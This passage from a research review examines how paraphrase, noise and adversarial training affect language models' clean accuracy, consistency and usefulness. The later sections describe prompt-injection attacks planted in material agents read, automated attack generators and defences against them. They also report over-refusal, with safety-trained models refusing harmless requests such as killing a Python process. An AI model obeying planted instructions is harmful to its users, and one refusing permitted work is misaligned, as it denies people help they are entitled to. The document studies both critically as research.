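$$\Pi=\frac{\text{average of }p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right, and $\bar p$ is its overall accuracy. The share is 0 if the model gets each question either right in every version or wrong in every version, and 1 if it gets every question right in the same proportion of its versions. Over all modifications, including typos, it was about a half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These figures are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers may have changed by chance.

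Paraphrases written to cause errors do more damage. The 3-billion-parameter generator from *Hallucination-R1* wrote five paraphrases of each TruthfulQA question, and the study counted only those that kept the meaning. GPT-5 got at least one paraphrase wrong for 14.6% of the questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 87.0%. The test leaves out questions that a model got wrong at first and right after rewording, so neither figure is a net loss.

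Small models' scores can vary widely even when the prompt is reworded neutrally. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.913 on a task under one wording of the prompt and 0.551 under another. Size alone does not prevent this, at least for the vision-language models in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which judge how well a robot has carried out an instruction.

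Reasoning before answering does not reliably prevent accuracy loss either. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop under three word-level changes only from 2.8 points to 2.4. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 had almost the same clean accuracy with and without its thinking mode, but in thinking mode it lost 14.7 points to keyboard typos, the largest drop among the frontier systems compared.

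If a model is already as accurate on paraphrases as on originals, paraphrase training can add little to average accuracy just by making the model less sensitive to wording. Its main benefit would be more consistent answers.

### The choice of baseline

A new text classifier has to be trained before it can do anything, so researchers naturally compare paraphrase training with normal training. A large language model can already do the task, which gives a second possible baseline: the untouched model. The two comparisons can give opposite answers, because any fine-tuning changes a model, with or without paraphrases. If $A$ is clean accuracy, then

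$$A_{\text{perturbed}}-A_{\text{untouched}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{normal}}-A_{\text{untouched}})}_{\text{effect of fine-tuning}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{perturbed}}-A_{\text{normal}})}_{\text{effect of the perturbations}}$$

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, measured all three accuracies. They fine-tuned code models on about 30,000 programming instructions, either unchanged or with changes to the wording such as typos, synonyms, back-translation and different tenses. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems in which a solution counts only if it passes all the problem's tests. They ran CodeLlama-7B at two levels of numerical precision.

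| Model | Clean: untouched | Clean: normal | Clean: perturbed | Modified: untouched | Modified: normal | Modified: perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 15.3% | 21.3% | 20.2% | 3.0% | 17.9% | 17.7% |
| StarCoder-3B | 20.2% | 25.3% | 24.3% | 3.1% | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| CodeGen-2B | 14.3% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 4.7% | 14.3% | 14.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 28.7% | 35.4% | 33.0% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 29.3% |
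| CodeLlama-7B, 16-bit | 28.6% | 37.9% | 37.5% | 3.1% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 49.4% | 51.5% | 50.0% | 20.2% | 45.2% | 42.4% |

"Normal" and "perturbed" refer to the fine-tuning data, and the last three columns give accuracy on modified prompts.

Fine-tuning on perturbed prompts raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.8 points over the untouched models but lowered it by 1.0 compared with normal fine-tuning. DeepSeek-Coder, for example, gained 0.6 points over the untouched model but lost 1.5 compared with normal fine-tuning. Every model followed this pattern except CodeGen-2B, whose accuracy fell compared with the untouched model but rose compared with normal fine-tuning, because normal fine-tuning made that model slightly worse.

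The baseline matters even more for robustness. Models trained on perturbed prompts scored 20.6 points higher on modified prompts than untouched models, but only 0.5 points higher than normally fine-tuned ones, so almost all of the apparent gain came from fine-tuning itself. DeepSeek-Coder showed no trade-off, because training on perturbed prompts lowered its accuracy on both clean and modified prompts.

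Comparing a fine-tuned model with the untouched version helps someone decide whether to fine-tune at all. Isolating the effect of the paraphrases requires comparing the paraphrase-trained model with one that had the same amount of fine-tuning on the original wording.

Liu and colleagues report a larger gain in robustness because they use a different measure, relative degradation, which is the drop from clean to modified accuracy divided by clean accuracy. This measure can improve when a model gets worse on clean prompts. For example, compared with normal fine-tuning, training StarCoder-1B on word-level changes lowered its clean accuracy from 21.3% to 17.1% and its accuracy on prompts with such changes from 18.4% to 16.5%. Its relative degradation fell from 13.6% to 3.5%, even though it was less accurate on both kinds of prompt.

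The same model's results also give some support to the view that the loss depends on the kind of perturbation. Its clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points after training on word-level changes and by 3.4 after training on typos and changes of letter case. After training on back-translation and changes of tense, which are the closest to paraphrasing, it fell by only 0.6 points, while accuracy on prompts with such changes rose from 18.9% to 20.0%. The evidence is thin because this study uses only 161 HumanEval problems, so a loss of 0.6 points is one problem and DeepSeek-Coder's loss of 1.5 points is two or three.

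A study of robot control shows that paraphrases can also account for nearly all of the benefit. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a language model fine-tuned to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The tested version had learned ten simulated tasks, each with one fixed instruction. It succeeded in 85.6% of trials with those instructions but 47.6% with paraphrases. Combining its actions over several paraphrases did not close this 38-point gap.

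They then trained the model further on the same demonstrations with paraphrased instructions, after which it did 2 points better on paraphrases than on the original wording. A control model given the same extra training with the original instructions still did 32 points worse on paraphrases. The model trained on paraphrases still depended on what the instruction said, so it had not become robust by ignoring the words.

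Ordinary fine-tuning probably helped the code models a lot and the robot only a little because their training data differed. The code models' thousands of different programming instructions already varied a lot in wording, while OpenVLA had seen only one wording per task. One weakness of the robot study is that an author who checked the 240 test paraphrases judged that 78 of them changed the task, though the losses were similar on the other 162.

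### More consistent answers with lower accuracy

*RoParQ* fine-tuned three small language models to check their own answers against a paraphrase. The new prompt instructs the model to restate the question, paraphrase it, and verify that the same option is still correct. The model then gives its answer and a short justification. Training used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

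The test questions come in three wordings, the original and two paraphrases. To measure consistency, the study takes the model's accuracy on each wording of a question, calculates the standard deviation of the three accuracies, and averages this over all $n$ questions:

$$\text{XParaCon}=-\log_2\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{SD}_i\Big)$$

A higher XParaCon score means more consistent answers. The average spread in accuracy across wordings is $2^{-\text{XParaCon}}$, so an increase of 1 in the score halves the spread. Suppose a model answers a question several times under each of three wordings, with the options in a different order each time. If it is always right under two wordings and right half the time under the third, the spread is about 24 percentage points.

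Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score rose from 1.924 to 2.316, which means its average spread fell from 26.4 points to 20.1. The table converts all the scores this way.

| Model | Subject | Accuracy | Average spread, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
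| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Llama lost 5.3 points of accuracy on mathematics while becoming more consistent, which the paper suggests may reflect a trade-off between consistency and correctness. Accuracy rose in the other five cases. Mistral became more accurate but less consistent on mathematics. This is not surprising for a weak model, because a model that gets every wording of a question wrong is perfectly consistent on it, and becomes less consistent when it starts to get some wordings right.

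The study pools the original questions with the paraphrases, so none of these figures measures clean accuracy. Llama could have lost 5.3 points on each of the three wordings, or more on the paraphrases and less on the originals.

The choice of questions may explain part of Llama's loss. The benchmark includes a question only if the original Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly under every order of the options for exactly one or two of the three wordings. In mathematics, this favoured questions on which Llama happened to do well. Its accuracy was about 57% on the full pool but 73.8% on the selected test questions. Some of those correct answers probably depended on details of the prompt and the model's exact parameters, so almost any change to either would have moved its accuracy back towards 57%. In general knowledge, Llama's accuracy was 78% both before and after selection, so it had no such advantage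 to lose, and its accuracy rose slightly after training.

Llama's gain in consistency is doubtful for the same reason. The selection removed every question on which its answers were fully consistent, so a different model or prompt would probably look more consistent on the remaining questions. The selection did not use the other two models' answers, and their spread changed by 2 points or less.

The fine-tuned models also used the new prompt during testing, while the untouched models used an ordinary one, so the prompt alone could have produced some of the changes. To separate these effects, the study would have needed to test an untouched model with the new prompt and a model fine-tuned only on the original questions.

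### Lost knowledge or fewer lucky answers?

*Hallucination-R1* trained on harder paraphrases. Its generator learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and becomes more likely to produce those with high rewards. The reward has three parts:

1. A paraphrase that changes the meaning, according to the language model DeepSeek-V3, gets nothing. One that keeps it gets 1 point.
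2. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning gets extra reward for being different from the other paraphrases of the same question.
3. In the second stage of training, Qwen2.5-3B answers the paraphrase. A wrong answer adds 2 points and a partly right one adds 1. If the answer is fully right, the whole reward falls to zero.

The researchers used this generator to paraphrase training questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, and discarded paraphrases that failed the meaning check. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give the correct answers to the rest. For testing, four different models wrote eight paraphrases of each question, and the study again kept only those with the same meaning. These are the results on SimpleQuestions with paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3:

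| Result for a question | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All paraphrases right | 5.7% | 18.3% |
| Some right, some wrong | 36.3% | 17.6% |
| All paraphrases wrong | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Perturbed accuracy (paraphrases counted one by one) | 21.6% | 26.3% |

Accuracy on all paraphrases of a question more than tripled. But the share of questions with at least one right answer fell from 42.0% to 36.0%, which could mean the model lost some knowledge.

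It could also be a side effect of consistency. A perfectly consistent model gets either all the paraphrases of a question right or none of them, so the share of questions with at least one right answer falls to the level of its perturbed accuracy. Before fine-tuning, when the model got mixed results on a question, it was right on roughly 44% of the paraphrases. After fine-tuning, 18.7 fewer questions in every 100 had mixed results. If the model had settled on one of its earlier answers at random, about 8 of these would have become entirely right and 10 or 11 entirely wrong. The actual net changes were 12.6 more questions entirely right and 6.1 more entirely wrong.

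So the share of questions with at least one right answer fell by less than consistency alone would predict, and perturbed accuracy rose by 4.7 points. This suggests that most of the fall came from removing answers that were right only under some wordings. Whether that is a loss depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a question once is better off on average, but a system that submits eight wordings of the same question and can identify a right answer would now get one less often.

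The effects on PopQA, another set of factual questions, were similar but smaller. With DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases, accuracy on all versions rose from 6.1% to 10.6%, and the share with at least one right answer fell from 26.5% to 24.5%. The model had not trained on PopQA, so part of the gain in consistency carried over to new questions.

However, the paper does not report Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the original questions, before or after fine-tuning, and it mentions only paraphrases in the training data. A model trained only on paraphrases could get worse at answering the original questions, and these results would not show it. The paper also does not include a comparison with a model fine-tuned on the original SimpleQuestions data. That fine-tuning might have produced some of the same gains by teaching the model facts or the expected form of an answer, much as normal fine-tuning did for the code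 models.

### Paraphrases inside the model

Instead of writing difficult paraphrases, Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, imitated them by changing a language model's internal state. They had noticed that the paraphrase with the worst answer tended to be further from the original prompt in the model's internal representation, although the correlation was modest (0.36). Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, therefore looks for the largest internal change that barely affects the loss:

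$$\max_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lvert J_\delta-J_0\rvert\le\epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the output of one layer, $J_0$ is the normal loss on the desired answer, $J_\delta$ is the loss with the change, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Each adversarial update works as follows:

1. Keep the model fixed and enlarge $\delta$ step by step.
2. After each step, adjust the penalty for breaking the limit on the loss, and increase it if $\delta$ has raised the loss too far.
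3. Then keep $\delta$ fixed and update the model to lower $J_\delta$.

The method mixes these updates with normal fine-tuning. It looks for the largest change that keeps the loss within a limit, whereas ordinary adversarial training looks for the highest loss from a change of fixed size. The limit is meant to preserve the meaning, a little like the way Zhu, Gu and colleagues create "friendly" sentences by stopping their changes just before the classifier's prediction changes.

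Fu and Barez fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on the preferred answers from a chat dataset. They tested the models on 100 prompts with ten paraphrases each. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with GPT-4's answer to the original prompt. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4o-mini preferred the fine-tuned model's answer, and the clean win rate uses only the original prompts.

| Fine-tuning | Llama clean | Llama average | Llama worst | Mistral clean | Mistral average | Mistral worst |
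|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15.1% | 15.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Paraphrases added | 11.5% | 13.8% | 1.8% | 9.7% | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| Consistency loss | 10.8% | 11.6% | 3.1% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 11.0% | 15.0% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 12.6% | 15.5% | 2.0% | 11.1% | 14.1% | 1.6% |

The "average" columns cover the different wordings of each prompt, and the "worst" columns count only the wording with the lowest score.

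All four alternatives lowered Llama's clean win rate, by 2.5 to 4.3 points, and all four raised Mistral's. Adding paraphrases lowered Llama's by 3.6 points and raised Mistral's by 1.8. This experiment has the right baseline, but 100 prompts are too few to measure differences of this size. The results also vary between comparisons in the same paper. Latent adversarial paraphrasing gave Llama-3-8B a clean win rate of 12.6% in this comparison and 10.2% in a second one, and its worst-case win rate was 2.0% in the first and 5.0% in the second. Those gaps are as large as many of the differences between methods.

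Standard tests of knowledge and common sense have many more questions, and there the paraphrases made almost no difference. Fu and Barez report average accuracy over six such tests:

| Fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59.9% | 58.7% |
| Paraphrases added | 59.9% | 58.7% |
| Consistency loss | 60.2% | 58.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 60.4% | 58.4% |

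Only latent adversarial training clearly lowers accuracy on both models. It changes the model's internal state to make the desired answer less likely, with no constraint to preserve the meaning. However, nearly all of Llama's loss comes from a 17.5-point drop on a set of easy science questions. Accuracy on the harder set from the same source fell by only 0.6 points, so this looks more like a problem with that one test than a general loss of knowledge.

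These tests mostly measure whether a model retains the knowledge it had before fine-tuning. They are a weaker measure of how well it answers ordinary requests, where the win rates for Llama and Mistral conflict. Fu and Barez also further trained two versions of Llama on human preferences, one after normal fine-tuning and one after latent adversarial paraphrasing. Their clean win rates were then almost equal, at 23.0% and 23.2%, but the average win rate over paraphrases was 24.6% for the normally fine-tuned version and 31.5% for the adversarially trained one.

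## Does adversarial training make chat models and agents less useful on ordinary requests?

Adversarial training sometimes makes chat models and agents less useful on ordinary requests, and the loss can be large. In one experiment, it cut the share of harmless tasks that a small agent completed from 40% to 15%. Other models kept their scores on general tests but began refusing harmless requests that looked dangerous. A few models lost almost nothing.

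A chat model, or an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and calendars), has no single figure for clean accuracy. Researchers use three measures instead:

- the share of harmless tasks that an agent completes when nobody is attacking it
- scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning or instruction following
- the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, called over-refusal.

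How adversarial training makes a model less useful depends on who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user wants harmful help and the model should refuse, but a model that overgeneralizes from this training will also refuse harmless requests. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone else has planted instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. The agent should ignore those instructions and finish the user's task, so stopping early is also a failure.

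### What the training rewards

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, trained agents against prompt injections with two standard objectives. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy recorded actions. They recorded the actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ with which the original model completed a task on clean material. They then trained it to take the same actions when the material $H'_t$ contained hostile instructions, by minimising

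$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid H'_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probability of each action. The second objective is reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the task itself and gets a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. Both kinds of training also included clean tasks.

For jailbreaks, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained a chat model alongside a second model that rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. Their method, AdvGame, rewards the chat model for helping with harmless requests and for offering a safe alternative to harmful ones. It maximises

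$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward for answering request $x$ with $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The second term penalises the trained model for moving away from the original, which helps to preserve its other abilities. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a form of consistency training instead, in which the model learns to refuse a disguised harmful request just as it refuses the direct one.

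A penalty for moving away from the original model can backfire against prompt injections, as Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, point out. The original model often obeys hostile instructions, so the penalty holds the trained model close to that behaviour. Their loss uses a different reference point, namely what the original model would do if the hostile text were not there:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x_{\text{attacked}})=\pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

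This resembles the consistency term in TRADES, but SecPO takes the clean output from a frozen copy of the original model, not the model being trained.

### Agents that complete fewer tasks

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark and tested them on 97 harmless tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The hostile text came from three automated systems: RL-Hammer, PISmith and their own PIPETTE-Red, which gets extra reward for finding new kinds of attack. The table shows the share of harmless tasks completed.

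| Model | Source of attacks | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 61.86% | 54.64% | 49.48% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 61.86% | 60.82% | 53.61% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 61.86% | 59.79% | 58.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 40.21% | 29.90% | 15.46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 40.21% | 25.77% | 16.49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 40.21% | 35.05% | 29.90% |

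Each task is worth about one percentage point, and each figure has a standard error of up to five points. Qwen's three losses after reinforcement learning, of seven, one and two tasks, could therefore all be due to chance. Llama's loss of 24 tasks after supervised fine-tuning on the RL-Hammer attacks is too large to be due to chance.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered task completion more than reinforcement learning did in all six comparisons, but it also gave better protection in all six. With the RL-Hammer attacks, for instance, the most effective of three unseen attacks succeeded against Llama 15% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 25% after reinforcement learning. The extra robustness may therefore account for some of the extra loss in task completion.

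The choice of attacks shows no such trade-off. Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the best protection with both methods and both models. Agents trained on them also completed the largest number of harmless tasks, except in one case where they completed one fewer than the best agent.

He and colleagues suggest a reason for each method's losses. Supervised fine-tuning gives an agent no feedback once it departs from the recorded actions, and the agent may learn to stop whenever it reads something phrased as a command. Reinforcement learning does give feedback, but an agent that ignores the attacker and stops too early gets the same reward, 0, as one that obeys the attacker.

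The paper's training method, PIPETTE-Blue, gives more detailed feedback. The agent first checks whether the material contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Training then favours words the model would be more likely to produce if told to ignore the hostile text than if told to follow it. After this training on the PIPETTE-Red attacks, Qwen completed 64.95% of the harmless tasks and Llama 41.24%, both slightly more than before. Qwen completed five more tasks than it did with plain reinforcement learning, and the word-by-word feedback accounted for four of them.

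Two larger models each completed one fewer task under the full PIPETTE method. Qwen3.6-27B fell from 93.81% to 92.78%, and GPT-OSS-20B from 50.52% to 49.48%. Size alone does not prevent losses, since a different defence, SecOPD, lowered Qwen3.6-27B to 84.54%. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6-27B adversarially and report no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics.

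All of these comparisons use the original model as the baseline, so some of the losses may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from training on attacks.

### Unchanged test scores and refused requests

General tests can miss the loss altogether. These are the results for AdvGame, before and after training:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 71.8 → 71.8 | 69.3 → 69.1 |
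| Following instructions (IFBench) | 29.4 → 30.7 | 28.2 → 26.4 |
| Answer quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 29.9 → 27.6 | 29.9 → 32.8 |
| Answer quality (Arena-Hard) | 55.5 → 61.3 | 33.6 → 41.0 |
| Compliance with harmless requests (XSTest) | 82.4% → 81.2% | 84.4% → 88.0% |
| Compliance with harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 100% → 94.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |
| Successful attacks (HarmBench) | 31.6% → 4.7% | 25.0% → 7.4% |

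Both sets of harmless requests include some that look harmful. The share of WildJailbreak requests that Llama failed to help with rose from about 1% to 30%, even though its training included other harmless requests from the same collection. Paulus and colleagues call this "slightly decreased compliance". Llama's other scores show no such drop, and its compliance on XSTest rose.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast. Their adversarially trained Llama-3.1-8B refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The loss was concentrated in fiction and role-play, which attackers often use to disguise harmful requests. The refusal test was easy because its 100 requests came from Alpaca, the same collection that supplied the harmless training examples.

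*AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the smallest losses in usefulness among chat models. Its models reason step by step before answering. A stronger model wrote 1,000 chains of reasoning, each containing a mistake and its correction. In 800, the mistake is to drift towards helping with a harmful request, and in the other 200 it is to start refusing a harmless one. The model being trained learns to reproduce the whole chain. Because the mistakes are written in advance rather than found by attacking the model as it trains, this is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training in the strict sense.

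| Test | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Math-500) | 92.8% → 93.4% | 97.0% → 96.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 51.3% → 49.3% | 71.4% → 69.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.6% → 36.5% | 53.0% → 52.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 16.8% → 18.0% | 10.8% → 12.5% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildJailbreak) | 10.4% → 12.7% | 16.0% → 18.0% |

Nine of the ten results got worse, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Each change could be noise, but together they suggest a slight real loss. In return, the success rate of harmful HarmBench requests fell from 51.0% to 4.5% for DeepSeek and from 24.0% to 4.0% for Qwen. STAR-1, which trains on the same number of examples but with flawless safety reasoning, raised refusals on XSTest to 42.0% for DeepSeek and 26.8% for Qwen.

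Zhu and colleagues also varied the mix of training examples while keeping the total at 1,000. More examples of resisting harmful requests made attacks less successful but increased refusals of harmless requests, and more examples of overcoming needless caution did the reverse. So a trade-off does appear when only the training of a given model changes.

### Why a comparison across models cannot settle it

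In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated ($r=-0.032$), so models that refused more harmless requests did not tend to comply with fewer harmful ones.

That result depends heavily on one model. On OR-Bench, a set of requests near the border between harmless and harmful, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Without that model, the correlation in the paper's figures is about −0.40, which could be due to chance with only 20 models. The scores for harmful compliance are also noisy, which weakens any correlation. The two language models that judged the answers agreed closely about refusals ($r=0.990$) but poorly about harmful compliance ($r=0.356$).

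Even a perfectly measured correlation of zero would not show that a model can be trained harder without becoming less useful on ordinary requests. Suppose two models, A and B, give each request a danger score and refuse any request above a threshold. In both models, the scores of harmless and harmful requests are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful requests score on average 4 points higher than harmless ones in model A, but only 2 points higher in model B. Each model's threshold starts halfway between its two averages, and stricter training lowers it by half a point.

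| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3% → 6.7% | 2.3% → 0.6% |
| B | 15.9% → 30.9% | 15.9% → 6.7% |

Stricter training makes models A and B both refuse more harmless requests and answer fewer harmful ones. A does better than B on both measures, before and after the training, because it is better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Across models, differences in this skill raise the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of answering harmful ones. Differences in strictness lower it, and the two effects can cancel out.

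Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As training continued, the models more often refused both harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar, such as "How to kill a python process". This was ordinary safety training on undisguised requests, but adversarial training can also continue for too long. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) stopped its training at step 30 because the model became less useful after that.

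Lu and colleagues explain the link through the similarity of requests inside the model. A training step on request $x$ changes the probability of refusing another request $x'$ roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse}\mid x')\;\propto\;K(x',x)$$

The tested models had very similar internal representations of harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes. An extra training stage before safety training pushed these representations apart. With this stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of harmless OR-Bench requests after the same safety training, compared with 34% without it. Llama-3-8B answered 85%, compared with 59%. Safety on harmful requests was only one or two points lower. Simply adding harmless lookalikes to the ordinary fine-tuning data gave 53% for Qwen and 59% for Llama. The extra stage also lowered Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions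 from 45% to 39%.

### Which explanations fit

The training method matters. With the same attacks, Llama completed up to 14 more harmless tasks after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, and PIPETTE-Blue eliminated the loss of usefulness. Lu and colleagues also got much better results by using harmless lookalikes differently. If a conflict in the data caused the loss of usefulness, such large improvements would come with a matching loss of robustness.

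Limited training data probably contributes to the loss of usefulness. In the PIPETTE experiments, both models lost less usefulness from supervised fine-tuning when the training set contained more attacks. Llama completed 15% of harmless tasks after training on 1,671 attacks, 16% after 1,783 and 30% after 2,112. But the largest set was also the most varied, and variety seems a likelier cause of the jump to 30% than the 329 extra attacks.

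False labels are an unlikely cause of the agents' losses, because the recorded actions are still correct after someone adds hostile text, and reinforcement learning checks whether the agent finished the task. False labels are a more plausible cause of over-refusal. Rewriting a harmful request can make it harmless, and training a model to refuse the harmless version teaches it to over-refuse. AdvGame uses a judge model to screen out rewrites that change the intent, but the judge can make mistakes.

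A conflict in the data could explain refusals only where the text leaves the intent unclear. A locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question in the same words, and training cannot teach a model to answer one and refuse the other. Agents face a similar problem when a user asks them to follow the instructions in an email that an attacker may have altered. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent knows which text to trust. Unclear intent does not explain why Llama-2, one of the models in the audit, refused to explain how to kill a Python process.

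The kind of perturbation seems to determine where the losses occur. General test scores hardly changed, but models refused more requests that resembled the attacks used in training. These refusals are obstinate errors, in which the model misses a change in meaning, as it does when it ignores an antonym.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train one model for increasing lengths of time on small and large sets of attacks with human-confirmed labels. A control model would get the same number of updates on harmless tasks alone. At each stage, they would measure how often new attacks succeed and how well the model performs on at least 1,000 harmless requests, which would cut the standard error to about 1.5 points. Several people would judge beforehand how clear each request's intent was.

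If the control model lost as much usefulness as the others, the cause would be fine-tuning itself. As with text classifiers, if the loss shrank with more data at the same level of robustness, the cause would probably be limited data; if it remained only on requests whose intent people disagreed about, the cause would probably be a conflict in the data.

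## What reduces the clean cost?

In image classifiers, extra training data and larger networks have done the most to reduce the clean cost, the clean accuracy a model loses through robust training. Keeping the perturbations moderate also helps. Three adversarial training methods from 2026 had much smaller effects on clean accuracy, and one of them usually lowered it. For language models, there is little evidence on whether more data or larger models reduce the clean cost, and combining a model's answers to paraphrases of the same input at test time has mostly failed to raise accuracy.

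### How much of the input to corrupt

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small transformer (4 million parameters) to predict the next number in arithmetic sequences such as 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7. They then fine-tuned copies of it on sequences with 10% to 90% of the numbers replaced by zeros, but kept the correct answers the same.

| Numbers replaced during fine-tuning | Clean accuracy |
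|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 60.0% |

The original model's accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers in a test sequence were corrupt. After fine-tuning at 50% corruption, accuracy didn't fall that far until about 90% of the numbers were corrupt. Fine-tuning at 70% or 90% corruption gave smaller gains in robustness and lower clean accuracy than fine-tuning at 50%.

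The clean cost probably arises because the fine-tuning set contained no intact sequences. The easiest way to continue a clean sequence is to compare neighbouring numbers, and a model trained at 90% corruption gets almost no practice at that. Two neighbours are both intact only 1% of the time at 90% corruption, compared with about a quarter of the time at 50%. A conflict in the data is an unlikely cause, because an intact sequence has one correct continuation, and even with 90% of a 150-number training sequence replaced, the 15 remaining numbers usually determine the rule. Adding intact sequences to the fine-tuning set would test whether their absence is the cause. Paraphrase augmentation normally keeps the original texts, so it should be less prone to this kind of loss.

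Garg and Beck also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions with deleted words, words replaced by function words such as "the", scrambled spelling or added irrelevant sentences. Fine-tuning generally made the model more robust, but no single amount of corruption was best. The gains were clearest in reading comprehension and smaller on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. Irrelevant sentences had done little harm before fine-tuning, so there was little room for improvement.

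Heavy corruption of real text can also remove the information needed to answer a question. Deleting half the words in a science question about warming hands left "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" The correct option, "dry palms", was still listed, but choosing it now involves some guessing. Scrambling the spelling of half the words left the question readable ("George wnats to wram his hndas"). The right amount of corruption therefore depends on the type of corruption, and a model trained to answer unreadable questions may learn to guess from the options.

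### When to add the noise

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, added random character errors to some of the examples used for instruction tuning, the stage at which a language model learns to follow requests. They compared the results with the same tuning on clean text:

| Model | Task | Clean accuracy | 10% of characters changed | 30% of characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
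| Qwen2.5-1.5B | News topics | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Film reviews | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | News topics | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Film reviews | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

Clean accuracy fell by 3 and 4 points in two of the four cases and was essentially unchanged in the other two, although the paper describes it as essentially unchanged in all four. In the two cases where it fell, the noise-trained model also did worse at every noise level up to 20% of characters, and better only at 30%.

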